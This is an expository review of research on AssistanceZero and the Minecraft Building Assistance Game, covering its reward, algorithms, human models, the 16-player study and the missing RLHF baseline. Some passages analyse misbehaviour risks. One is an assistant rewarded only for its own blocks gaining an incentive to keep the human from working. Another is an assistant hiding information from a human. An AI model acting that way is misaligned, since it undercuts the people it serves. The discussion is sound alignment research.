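The assistant sees every change to the grid and which player last changed each location, but the players can't send messages. MBAG can therefore test goal inference and learning from corrections, but not whether an assistant asks when unsure. It also tests, to some extent, whether the assistant can tolerate inconsistent behaviour, because the simulated human in the main experiments imitates recorded players, including their mistakes.

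### What the reward pays for

The reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current grid s into the goal house θ. Both players receive the amount by which this distance falls:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ),

where s′ is the grid after they have acted. A correct block change therefore earns +1 and a wrong one −1. The formula printed in the paper has the two terms the other way round, which would punish every correct block, but the accompanying text gives the signs as they are here.

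The paper is also inconsistent about the reward for placing the wrong type of block where a different type is needed. An appendix gives the reward as 0. By the edit distance it should be −1, because an empty location is one action away from being right, while a wrong block has to be broken and then replaced. The main text and the code both agree with −1. The instructions on PyPI's *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, a page in the public index of Python software, refer to data folders with "place_wrong_reward_-1" in their names.

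Suppose the goal is a row of three blocks: stone, stone, planks. The grid starts empty, so d = 3. The human builds from left to right, one block per step, and replaces any wrong block. On step 2, while the human places the middle block, the assistant can place a block in the right-hand location or wait. Laidlaw and colleagues use a discount factor of γ = 0.95.

| Assistant's move on step 2 | Reward at each step | Discounted total | Blocks the human places or breaks |
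|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 1, 1, 1 | 2.85 | 3 |
| Places planks (right) | 1, 2 | 2.90 | 2 |
| Places stone (wrong) | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 2.76 | 4 |

Without discounting, all three rows would total 3. The rewards always add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, regardless of who placed the blocks or how many mistakes they fixed. The reward therefore includes no penalty for the human's work, unlike the doorman game, which penalized users for every door they opened. Help increases the discounted total only if it makes rewards arrive earlier, or if the house would otherwise be unfinished when the game ends after 1,500 steps. The reward doesn't show whether an assistant saves the human effort, so the researchers count the human's actions separately.

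The example also shows how sure an assistant should be before it guesses. If only the immediate reward counts, a guess is worthwhile when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Over the whole game, a right guess gains 0.05 and a wrong one loses 0.09 because the human has to stop and repair it, so the assistant should guess only if it is at least 66% sure.

Discounting also has a drawback. A block placed 50 steps from now counts for only 8% as much as one placed immediately, so the assistant has little reason to delay building to gain information that becomes useful much later.

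### Why a standard algorithm learns to do almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO is model-free, so it doesn't predict what will happen next. The assistant plays many games, and PPO makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected and less likely if they led to less. The assistant trained with the simulated human, which stayed fixed throughout.

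PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the goal, but it contributed nothing when the goal was hidden. The simulated human placed and broke 203 blocks with the assistant and 200 without it.

An untrained assistant acts roughly at random. If it places a random block where the house has a wall, it picks the right type one time in nine, so it scores 1/9 − 8/9 = −0.78 on average. Where the house has no block, it loses a full point every time. Early in training, the assistant therefore learns to stop building, because building loses points and waiting doesn't. It then has little chance to discover that building earns points after it has watched the human for a while.

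Noise in the reward makes this worse. Placing a block that is 70% likely to be right gives an average reward of 0.4, but in any one game the reward is either +1 or −1. PPO receives that reward added to the human's reward on the same step and both players' rewards on later steps. From this total, it has to learn how to guess the house and how to act on the guess at the same time.

The researchers made three changes in turn. They removed the network's memory, which surprisingly helped a little. They then rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Finally, they added a training signal that pushed the assistant towards the right block type whenever it built in a location that was part of the house, and they phased this signal out over the first two million steps. With all three changes, the assistant built 7.2% of the house.

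This PPO variant was the best of 21 in a fuller comparison, and only one other built more than 1%. Several had a negative net contribution, the worst being −14.4%. Adding a second output that had to predict the goal house reduced the best variant's contribution from 7.2% to 2.8%, so training the network to predict the goal wasn't enough to improve the assistant while PPO still chose its actions.

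Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks removes much of the noise. Without this change, the researchers found that their PPO assistants tended to wander around or to place and break the same block repeatedly. But they point out that training with this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. In the three-block row, suppose the human places two blocks and the assistant places one. The shared reward gives the assistant 3 points before discounting, and placing all three itself would not earn it more. If only its own blocks count, it gets 1 point, and it could get 3 by somehow keeping the human away from the row. This gives the assistant an incentive to take over work that the human was doing well. Laidlaw and colleagues raise this as a risk but don't report seeing it happen, and their assistants were probably too weak to do it.

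### Searching ahead when the goal is hidden

The researchers' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the human's goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which De Peuter and Kaski's advising assistant also uses.

AlphaZero can simulate a chess game exactly because it knows the rules. An assistant in MBAG lacks two things that it needs for a simulation. It doesn't know the human's next action, so it can't tell what the grid will look like, and it doesn't know the goal, so it can't tell how much reward a move will earn. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network to predict both. The network reads the history h of everything that has happened so far and has four outputs, or heads:

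- The policy head suggests which actions the assistant should consider.
- The value head estimates how much reward is still to come.
- The goal head gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house.
- The human-action head gives the probability of each action the human might take next.

The goal head reduces the problem of 10^400 goals to 1,100 locations with ten probabilities each. To choose an action, the assistant runs a series of simulations, each of which works as follows:

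1. Starting from the current history, pick the assistant action a with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average result of trying a so far, π is the policy head's suggestion, N(h) and N(h, a) count earlier simulations through h and through a, and c controls how much the search explores.
2. Draw a human action at random from the human-action head's probabilities.
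3. Work out the new grid from the rules of the game, and add both actions to the history to get h′.
4. Estimate the reward as the average over goals, Σ p̂(θ | h′) · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where p̂ is the goal head's prediction.
5. Repeat until the simulation reaches a history that the search hasn't visited before. Ask the network for its four predictions there.
6. Pass the discounted rewards, plus the value head's estimate of the rest, back to every step along the way.

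The formula in step 1 favours both actions that have done well and promising-looking ones the search has rarely tried. After 100 simulations in training, or 20 in tests, the assistant mostly chooses the actions the search visited most often.

The sum in step 4 runs over all the goals, but it is easy to calculate because changing a block affects the edit distance at only one location, so ten probabilities are enough. If the goal head gives an empty location a 70% chance of being stone, 20% of planks and 10% of air, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and placing planks is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

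The same arithmetic explains how the assistant can respond to a correction. On their website, Laidlaw and colleagues show the assistant building a stone wall one block too high. When the human breaks one block of the extra row, the assistant helps break the others. Before the correction, the goal head might have given the blocks in that row a 70% chance of being right, which makes breaking one worth −0.4. If the correction lowers that chance to 20%, breaking one is worth +0.6. The goal head learns what broken blocks usually mean, so nobody has to program the assistant to treat them as corrections.

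Separate probabilities for each location lose some information. Suppose a wall is equally likely to be all stone or all planks. The goal head can only give each location a 50% chance of each, which doesn't record that the blocks must match. The search recovers part of this information by running the network again after each simulated human action. If the human places one stone block, the chance of stone might rise to 95% along the whole wall. Placing another stone block there, which was worth 0 before the human's move, is then worth 0.9, so the search can estimate that waiting a step is better than guessing. The assistant can therefore account for the value of information even though it can't ask questions. But a hundred simulations don't reach far into a game of 1,500 steps, so the search relies on the value head to estimate most of the later rewards.

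De Peuter and Kaski's search draws one possible goal for each simulation, but AssistanceZero never commits to a goal, even within a simulation.

As a refinement to step 4, Laidlaw and colleagues judge the human's block with the updated prediction p̂(θ | h′) and the assistant's block with the earlier prediction p̂(θ | h). A human who knows the goal usually places the right block, so the human's action is evidence that the block is right. The assistant doesn't know the goal, so its action provides no evidence about it. In the wall example, the updated prediction would give the assistant's stone block a 95% chance of being right in half of the simulations and a 5% chance in the other half. The earlier prediction gives the average, 50%, directly and with less noise.

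### How the network learns

AssistanceZero alternates between playing games and training the network on them. The training program has a record of which house each simulated human was building, information the assistant lacked during the game. It can therefore train the goal head on the correct block for all 1,100 locations at every recorded step, whereas PPO learns mainly from a noisy total reward.

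The training loss is a weighted sum of five terms. In the table, KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. All predictions depend on the history at that step.

| What the term trains | Loss at one step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy head, to match the choices of the tree search | KL(π_search ‖ π) | 1 |
| Value head, to match the discounted reward that followed | (V̂ − actual reward)² | 0.01 |
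| Goal head, to predict the true house | −log p̂(θ) | 3 |
| Goal head, to stay close to the prediction it made at the time | KL(p̂ ‖ p̂_old) | rises from 0 to 30 |
| Human-action head, to predict what the human did | −log p̂(a_H) | 1 |

The logarithm in the goal term penalises confident mistakes. If the right block is stone, giving stone a probability of 70% adds 0.36 to the loss, while giving it 5% adds 3.0. A network that minimises this loss on average has to give accurate probabilities, so the goal head learns to approximate the Bayesian update described earlier. It learns this from many games in which a simulated human builds a known house, without a formula for the human model. The approximation holds only when the house is like those in the training set and the human behaves like the simulated one.

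The fourth term, a belief penalty, is meant to reduce overfitting. Laidlaw and colleagues noticed that the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had most recently trained on, probably because the training data covers only a few hundred houses at a time. They run 256 games in parallel, record 64 steps of each before every round of training, and keep only the last 16 rounds of data, while a full game takes about 23 rounds. The network can therefore start to predict those same houses everywhere. The penalty discourages large changes to its earlier predictions when it is trained on the correct goals.

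### Results with a simulated human

Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant in 1,000 games on houses from the test set. The table gives averages per game. The count of human actions includes placing and breaking blocks but not moving. The changes to PPO are cumulative.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
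| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| … and paid only for its own blocks | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| … and with the block-type signal | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The simulated human took 21% fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and more of the house got built. Both results matter because an assistant could also reduce the human's actions by getting in the way. The share of the house that the human built fell from 71% to 53%, a relative drop of about 25%, so each of the human's actions achieved slightly less on average. The assistant may have placed the easy blocks, or the human may have spent some actions undoing the assistant's mistakes.

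The simulated human is a poor builder and leaves almost 30% of the house unfinished when it works alone. The assistant was tested on new houses but with the same simulated human it had trained with, so 27% is closer to a best case than to a prediction about real people. Fern and colleagues had the same problem when they tested their look-ahead search on the user model it planned with. Laidlaw and colleagues later compared other human models and ran a trial with real players.

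PPO also had less training. Based on the paper's settings, it played about 4.9 million steps, while AssistanceZero played about 8.2 million and ran up to 100 simulations for each. More training might have helped PPO somewhat, but most of its variants built nothing or did damage, and it is hard to see how more training on the same noisy reward would have brought them to 27%.

### What each part contributes

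Turning off the tree search during tests made no difference. With the policy head choosing actions directly, the assistant built 27.3% of the house, and the human again took 158 actions. The network had evidently learned to make the same choices as the search, so AssistanceZero's lead over PPO doesn't come from searching during the game. Skipping the search also means the assistant needs less computation to run. The instructions on PyPI suggest 20 simulations if the computer has a graphics card and only one, which skips the search, if it doesn't.

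Search during training may still be essential, because the policy head learns by imitating it. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report a version that trains without search. The closest evidence is the PPO variant that had to predict the goal as well as act. It had a similar training signal for its predictions but no planner that used them, and it did badly. This suggests the benefit comes from planning with the predicted goal, although the two algorithms differ in several other ways.

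The researchers also removed two other parts of AssistanceZero, one at a time. These results have wider margins of error than the main ones, and the complete algorithm scored slightly lower here.

| Version | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.5% | 154 | 25.2% (± 4.6) |
| Without the belief penalty | 76.8% | 167 | 18.1% (± 5.1) |
| Without memory | 69.0% | 192 | −0.6% (± 5.2) |

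Memory is indispensable, as the theory predicts. The size of the effect is surprising, though, because even without memory, the network's input includes which player last changed each location. The network could in principle use this to continue the pattern of the human's blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues don't examine why this isn't enough.

PPO, however, did slightly better without memory. Its reward was probably too noisy to train a network with memory, which has more to learn. AssistanceZero's goal head is given the correct goal at every step of training, so it has a much better chance of learning which past events matter.

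The evidence for the belief penalty is weaker. Removing it lowered performance by 7 percentage points, but the margins of error overlap. The number of actions the human took also rose from 154 to 167, which suggests that the penalty helps.

### What others have done with it

The workshop paper *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) presented AssistanceZero with results from simulated humans a year before the full paper appeared. The code is public, and MBAG is practical for a university laboratory because its simulator runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft, but other research groups do not seem to have adopted MBAG by late 2026.

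The most visible reuse is a demonstration by Gensyn, a company that works on decentralised machine learning. Gensyn says in *Introducing BlockAssist* that its Minecraft assistant follows the AssistanceZero setup, with a hidden goal, predictions of the human's actions and tree search. After each session, the player's computer trains an updated assistant on a recording of the game. The player then uploads the result to a public website and earns a place on a leaderboard. Gensyn claims that this approach scales better than RLHF because it captures people's preferences without anyone having to label data.

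The launch post contains no measurements of how much the assistant helps or whether it improves as people play. One player's session also provides very little data compared with the 8.2 million steps AssistanceZero trained on. According to Gensyn's *BlockAssist (Paused)*, the company has since stopped maintaining the project, which was meant to demonstrate the idea and let people take part in decentralised training.

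Most newer research uses much smaller sets of goals. In *MindZero* (2026), a person in a gridworld wants to join two blocks of particular colours, and a helper has to work out which two. *MindZero* scores the helper by how much sooner the person finishes. This score reflects the time lost when a helper commits to the wrong goal and has to change course, which MBAG captures only through its discount factor. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block game has two goals, and their exact method can't handle MBAG, which has far more goals than actions.

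Ananthakrishnan and colleagues list AssistanceZero among the algorithms that perform well in experiments, but say that provably optimal learning in assistance games remained an open problem. The guarantees they prove don't extend to MBAG, partly because their algorithms' running time grows with the number of possible goals.

Laidlaw and colleagues would like to use the same method to train language models. Chat messages would replace block changes, and each goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the human, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions, because a task could be too complicated for the human to explain in one or two messages. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the human, so the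 assistant would gain from fixing bugs the human hadn't noticed.

This plan would give up two advantages of MBAG. First, MBAG computes the reward exactly from the blueprint, whereas a language model judge can be wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistant would have less reason to deceive a judge that is as capable as itself and knows the task, but they haven't tested this. Second, every goal in MBAG has the same 1,100 parts, each with ten possible values, and the goal head relies on this. A written task has no such grid, so the assistant would need another way to represent what it believes the human wants.

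## Human models and the player study in the Minecraft Building Assistance Game

AssistanceZero's first results came from a single simulated human, and an assistant that has learned one human's habits may misinterpret other people's actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that an assistant's belief depends on both the action it has just seen and the whole policy it attributes to the human. Placing a stone block is evidence about the house only if the human would have acted differently with a different blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore built eight human models, trained an assistant with each, and tested one of these assistants with 16 real players.

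### Eight simulated builders

Two of the human models learn only from reward. The researchers trained one with PPO and one with AlphaZero to build houses alone from a visible blueprint. The PPO model also gets a small bonus for being unpredictable, which makes it roughly Boltzmann-rational.

Three models imitate human play through behaviour cloning (BC), which Carroll and colleagues also used in Overcooked. The researchers recorded 18 games by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. In nine games the person built alone, and in the other nine an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. The two could communicate only through their actions. BC-alone learned from the solo games, BC-with-assistant from the assisted ones, and BC-combined from all 18.

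Eighteen games is very little data, so the researchers varied it by randomly swapping block types during training. Stone might become planks in both the blueprint and the half-built wall, which teaches the network to place whatever the blueprint requires. They also gave the network a memory and its own previous action as input. The formal game assumes that a human's next move depends only on the current state and the goal, but the network predicted people better with memory. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that memory also lets one model stand in for players of varying skill.

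The last three models use piKL, which adds a search to each BC model. The search uses AssistanceZero's formula, but replaces the policy head's suggestion with the BC model's estimate of what a person would do. A small value of the formula's constant c makes the simulated human pursue reward, and a large value keeps its behavior close to the recordings.

The researchers measured prediction by cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model gave to the action a person took. Lower values mean better predictions. The researchers also had each model build 1,000 houses alone.

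| Human model | Cross-entropy, people playing alone | Cross-entropy, people with an assistant | House built after 5 minutes | House built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| BC-alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| BC-with-assistant | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| BC-combined | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL-alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
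| piKL-with-assistant | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL-combined | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 1.98 means that piKL-combined typically gave the person's action a probability of about 14%, which is good given that there are about 20,000 possible actions. The PPO model's 12.23 corresponds to a probability of about one in 200,000. Random guessing would score 9.9, so the PPO model did worse than chance because it gave high probabilities to actions that people didn't take.

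This result counts against the Boltzmann formula that most of the smaller testbeds use, but the test is a little unfair. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for only one size of bonus for unpredictability, and a noisier builder would have scored better. But more noise alone wouldn't have taught the model the order in which people like to build.

The BC models predict people best but build far too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. A small mistake puts the model in a situation unlike any in the recordings, where it makes more mistakes. Adding search fixes the pace and makes the predictions only slightly worse. The close match with human speed is partly the result of tuning. In five minutes, piKL-combined finishes 60% of the house with c = 10, 44% with c = 30, and 36% with c = 50. The researchers chose c = 30 because the model then predicted people fairly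 well and built at about their speed.

The search worsens the predictions more when the person has help, raising cross-entropy by 0.21 for assisted play and 0.09 for solo play. Assisted play is also the case that matters for training an assistant. The gap probably arises because piKL plans as though the other player will do nothing. A real person might leave a wall to an assistant that has already started on it, but the search doesn't account for that. For the same reason, piKL's plans never include teaching the assistant, so any teaching it does must come from the recordings.

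More recordings would probably improve the human models, since BC-combined predicts assisted play better than the model trained only on assisted games, even though half of its data comes from people playing alone.

### Mixing assistants and humans

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with every model for 100 games per pairing. The table shows the average number of blocks the simulated human placed or broke, for four of the models and for the median of all eight.

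| Assistant trained with | BC-combined human | piKL-combined human | AlphaZero human | PPO human | Median of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No assistant) | 200 | 250 | 519 | 389 | 241 |
| PPO | 191 | 230 | 368 | 401 | 227 |
| AlphaZero | 192 | 215 | 346 | 434 | 212 |
| BC-alone | 164 | 208 | 462 | 537 | 204 |
| BC-with-assistant | 163 | 204 | 358 | 507 | 190 |
| BC-combined | 166 | 204 | 357 | 529 | 201 |
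| piKL-alone | 171 | 192 | 319 | 444 | 181 |
| piKL-with-assistant | 166 | 187 | 316 | 429 | 176 |
| piKL-combined | 159 | 183 | 352 | 450 | 182 |

The piKL models produced the best assistants, even when the assistants were paired with other human models. With the BC-combined human model, the assistant trained with piKL-combined did about as well as the one trained with BC-combined. But with the piKL-combined human model, the BC-combined assistant saved 46 actions, while the piKL-combined assistant saved 67. The model that predicted people best was therefore not the best one to train with. A human model that builds competently probably gives the assistant more realistic practice with the later stages of a house.

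In the Minecraft game, a bad human model mostly led to weak help. Even the assistant trained with the PPO human lowered the median from 241 actions to 227. In the bandit experiments by Chan and colleagues, by contrast, a wrong model often left the human worse off than no help at all. The Minecraft assistants did make more work for their partner when that partner was the PPO human, and this included the assistant trained with it. The PPO human finishes almost the whole house in five minutes, which probably leaves an assistant little time to work out the goal before it gets in the way.

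The cross-test is weaker evidence about real people than its size suggests. Six of the eight human models are based on the same recordings of five people, and each piKL model contains one of the BC models, so an assistant could do well with all six and still fail with someone who wasn't recorded.

Laidlaw and colleagues continued with the assistant trained with piKL-combined. The one trained with piKL-with-assistant had a slightly lower median (176 versus 182), but 100 games are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

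### Comparison with autocomplete and fine-tuning

The researchers compared this assistant with two others that imitate the usual steps for training a language model. To train the first, the pretrained assistant, they had the BC-combined human model build houses in 10,000 games, deleted the blueprint from the records, and trained a network to predict the next action. The assistant takes the action it predicts the human would take, much as GitHub Copilot completes a programmer's code.

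To make the assistant act only when confident, the researchers sampled its actions at a temperature of 0.3, which exaggerates differences between probabilities. Suppose the network predicts a 30% chance that the human will move up and a 7% chance for each of ten spots where the human might place a block. The human will place a block 70% of the time, but no single spot is likely. At a temperature of 0.3, the assistant moves up 93% of the time and rarely places a block.

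The second assistant adds supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained model learns to imitate good examples, in this case the experienced player's moves in the nine assisted games. SFT is also usually the first stage of RLHF for chat assistants. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings and kept the best.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Built by the assistant |
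|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistance-game policy reduced the simulated human's actions by 27%, while the other two reduced them by about 2%. The margin of error on the 179 figure is ±11, far too small to affect this comparison.

The assistance-game policy had an advantage in this test because its partner was piKL-combined, the human model it had trained with, while the researchers had chosen the fine-tuned assistant's settings by testing it with BC-combined. But the assistance-game policy also saved BC-combined 41 actions out of 200 in the cross-test, so unfamiliarity with the partner can't explain most of the gap.

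The difference in how much each assistant practised helping matters more. The fine-tuned assistant was pretrained on how people build, not on how to assist them, and learned to help from nine games by one expert. The assistance-game policy practised helping for millions of steps, with a reward calculated from the true blueprint. The results show that this practice helps a lot in MBAG, but not that it has to take the form of an assistance game.

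### The study with 16 players

The player study paired both assistants with people they had not worked with before. The researchers gave each of 16 players a different house from the test set, which the player saw as a transparent blueprint over the game. After one practice build, each player built the house once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with the AssistanceZero assistant, and once with an expert human who, like the assistants, couldn't see the blueprint.

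Players built the same house five times, and people get better with practice. To keep this from favouring one condition, the researchers arranged the orders in Latin squares, so that each condition came first, second, third and last equally often. They didn't tell players which assistant they had or that the three assistants differed. After each round, players rated the assistant and answered questions such as whether it had understood their intentions and whether they would have liked it to be more or less active.

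On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings for overall helpfulness were:

- fine-tuned assistant: 1.7 (± 0.3)
- AssistanceZero assistant: 3.1 (± 0.4)
- expert human: 4.0 (± 0.5)

The margins are 90% confidence intervals. The intervals for the two AI assistants are well separated, so 16 people are enough to show that players found AssistanceZero more helpful. Its rating was about 60% of the way from the fine-tuned assistant's to the expert's. Laidlaw and colleagues call it "nearly as helpful" as the expert in one place and say it leaves a "sizeable gap" in another. The second description fits the numbers better.

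Players also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). The researchers divided each player's count by the same player's count when building alone, to account for differences in house size. The test was one-sided, meaning it checked only for a decrease, which makes significance easier to reach. A plot shows the size of the reduction, but the text gives no average, so the result can't be compared exactly with the 27% saving in simulation. The researchers also report actions rather than minutes, and a player who places fewer blocks but spends time watching the assistant may not finish any sooner.

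Still, this is better evidence than most of the earlier testbeds offer. The assistant had never met these players or seen their houses, and it had learned about people only through a model built from five other people. Carroll and colleagues found that the benefit of a good human model shrank when real people replaced simulated ones. The benefit may have shrunk here too, but a useful part of it remained.

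### Learning from a broken block

In their comments, players singled out how the assistant responded to corrections. After a player broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would often break the rest, as it did with the stone wall that was one block too high. Laidlaw and colleagues call this behaviour emergent on their website.

When a player breaks a block, the whole top row may be wrong, only that block may be wrong (perhaps the player wants a gap there), or the player may have slipped. The right response depends on how often the assistant expects the player to slip. Suppose the assistant starts with the probabilities in the first column below, and a player who sees a wrong block breaks it on the next step half the time. A careful player breaks a correct block by mistake 1% of the time, and a clumsy one 10% of the time.

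| Explanation | Before | After one break by a careful human | After one break by a clumsy human |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole top row is wrong | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Only this block is wrong | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| The wall was right and the human slipped | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

In the three-block example, a guess was worthwhile if it was at least 66% likely to be right, so the assistant should help the careful human remove the rest of the row immediately but wait for the clumsy one to break a second block. If the clumsy human then breaks the neighbouring block, the probability that the whole row is wrong rises to 87%. AssistanceZero doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but its goal head learns something similar from how its simulated human behaves. If the simulated human makes more mistakes than real players do, the assistant will be slow to act on real players' corrections.

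The evidence for this behaviour is players' comments and selected videos. Laidlaw and colleagues don't count how often players corrected the assistant, how often it drew the right conclusion, or how often it broke blocks that the player wanted to keep. The survey asked whether each assistant learned from its mistakes, but this measures only players' impressions. A simple test would be to place known errors in a half-built house, have the player remove one, and count what the assistant does next.

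### The missing RLHF baseline

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they never test an assistant trained with RLHF. In a summary for general readers, they say they compared their assistant with one developed using "similar techniques to ChatGPT". This overstates the similarity, since the fine-tuned assistant went through only the first stage of ChatGPT's training process and received no training on human preferences.

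One reason they give is that RLHF is usually designed for a single actor, while MBAG has two. RLHF could avoid this problem the same way AssistanceZero does, by holding the simulated human's policy fixed so that the assistant is the only decision-maker.

They also argue that raters couldn't judge the assistant's actions. In RLHF for chatbots, people usually compare conversations that differ only in the last message. The equivalent in MBAG would be to compare single actions, but more than half of these only move the assistant, and it is hard to say whether moving left is more helpful than moving up. This is a good argument against comparing single actions, but it doesn't apply to a rater who watches two whole games and picks the one with the better assistant.

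*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) had already done something similar with conversations. In its main test, a teacher model explains a topic to a simulated student. The feedback is a preference between two complete lessons, and the training method estimates how each of the teacher's messages contributed. Teachers trained this way did significantly better than those trained with ordinary RLHF, which treats every message as a separate problem. In another test, with a simulated car dealer trying to get a high price, learning from preferences between whole conversations worked about as well as learning from the price itself.

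Shani and colleagues also explain why comparing whole conversations matters when judging a chatbot's questions. Answering a user directly is usually best, but a chatbot that knows too little should ask for details. A rater who sees only the question can't tell whether it was worth asking, because that depends on what the user says next and how the chatbot uses it. Laidlaw and colleagues cite this paper when they say that RLHF discourages clarifying questions. The criticism is fair for RLHF that rates single replies, but the paper also describes how to avoid the problem by comparing whole conversations.

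The method might not transfer easily to Minecraft. A language model supplied the preferences in the teaching test, so the results don't show how well human raters would do. A game in MBAG can also last 1,500 steps, and one preference between two games gives little information about which of those steps helped.

Laidlaw and colleagues' last reason is that fine-tuning alone often brings language models close to the performance of RLHF. Their own results suggest that this doesn't hold in MBAG, where further training had plenty of room to improve on imitation. The fine-tuned assistant built 3% of the house and players found it no help at all, but they gave a rating of 4.0 to the expert, who played under the same restrictions.

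An RLHF assistant might well have failed anyway. RLHF commonly uses PPO to maximise the learned reward, and the best PPO assistant in MBAG built only 7.2% of the house even with exact rewards. A reward fitted to raters' preferences would be less accurate, although RLHF would have the advantage of starting from the fine-tuned model. But such a failure would mainly confirm that PPO performs poorly when the goal is hidden.

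A more informative test would keep AssistanceZero's search and simulated human, and replace only the blueprint-based reward with one fitted to raters' choices between whole games. This would show how much the exact reward contributes, which matters because most real tasks have no blueprint to score against. The study is good evidence that an assistance game can train a useful assistant in a large environment, but it provides almost no evidence about whether RLHF could have trained an equally good one.

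### Deception, fixed goals and silence

Laidlaw and colleagues also say that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the reward depends on the true goal and not on what the human thinks of the result. Neither the simulations nor the player study measured deception. MBAG would be poorly suited to measuring it, since both players can see every block and the assistant can't send messages.

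The claim is also too broad in theory. Emmons and colleagues showed that an assistant with exactly the human's reward can still gain by hiding information when the human and the assistant each see only part of the world. They call this interference instead of deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, only with less certainty. The Minecraft players knew nothing about their assistants' policies, and most users of real assistants are in the same position. If an assistant hid something from people in that position, they could easily end up believing something false.

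The players' goals were also unusually clear. Each player had a finished blueprint on screen and had already built the house at least once before an assistant joined. People who ask for help with a house, an essay or a program often discover what they want as they go, as in the bandit problem that Chan and colleagues studied. The Minecraft study shows that the assistant can infer a fixed goal from someone who knows it exactly. An assistant that has learned to treat every broken block as a correction might misread a player who has changed their mind, although it would still be right to remove the block.

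Finally, the study couldn't test verbal questions, because even the human expert had to work in silence. In the later language-based game by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the assistant can ask the user what they meant. In MBAG, the closest it can come to asking is to place a block and see whether the player breaks it, which saves the player an action if the guess is right and adds one if it is wrong.

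## Minecraft building benchmarks in which the builder can ask a question

Other Minecraft benchmarks have a chat channel, which MBAG lacks, so the builder can ask what an instruction means. Their designers did not design them as assistance games, and they define no shared reward for both players to maximise. But one player knows what to build and the builder has to find out, so these benchmarks can test whether the builder asks questions when it is unsure.

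### An assistant that players can talk to

*Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?* (Szlam, Gray and colleagues, 2019) argued for an assistant that does many simple jobs, which people may describe poorly, instead of one hard job superhumanly well. Ordinary scripts can handle walking and building in Minecraft, so the main difficulty left is working out what the player wants.

In one imagined exchange, a player asks for a tower 15 blocks tall with a giant smiley on top, then interrupts to say that every other block should be red. The assistant doesn't know the phrase and asks, "What is 'every other'?" The player answers by stacking blocks in alternating colours, and the assistant learns the pattern. In another, the player sends the assistant to the tower with the gargoyles. The assistant doesn't know what a gargoyle is, but it can see only one tower, so it walks there first and asks afterwards.

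Szlam and colleagues said this kind of dialogue was beyond the technology of the time. They also didn't want the assistant to bother players with "a succession of annoying questions".

*CraftAssist* (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, 2019) describes the software their group released for this research. Players chat with a bot on a Minecraft server, and researchers record what happens. The software has no reward function, because players choose the tasks and judge the results. This suits open-ended play, but it gives researchers no direct measure of how much a question helped.

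### Architects and builders

IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding) was a competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2021 and 2022. Its two roles come from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, which *BAP v2* (2025) describes as a collection of 509 dialogues between people. An architect, who sees a target structure but can't place blocks, tells a builder, who can't see the target, what to build. In an example from *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment by Interacting with Agents* (2023), the architect requests a yellow 6, the builder asks where it starts, and the architect replies that it starts behind the 7.

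Builders in the first competition could not ask questions. In *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2022) distinguish a "silent" builder from an interactive one that can ask, and say they postponed the interactive one because it was too difficult. The silent builders read a dialogue between two people and tried to reproduce what those people had built. The winning program acted mostly at random but favoured block colours mentioned in the dialogue. Its completion score was 0.365, compared with 0.34 for a trained neural network, and three human judges also preferred it.

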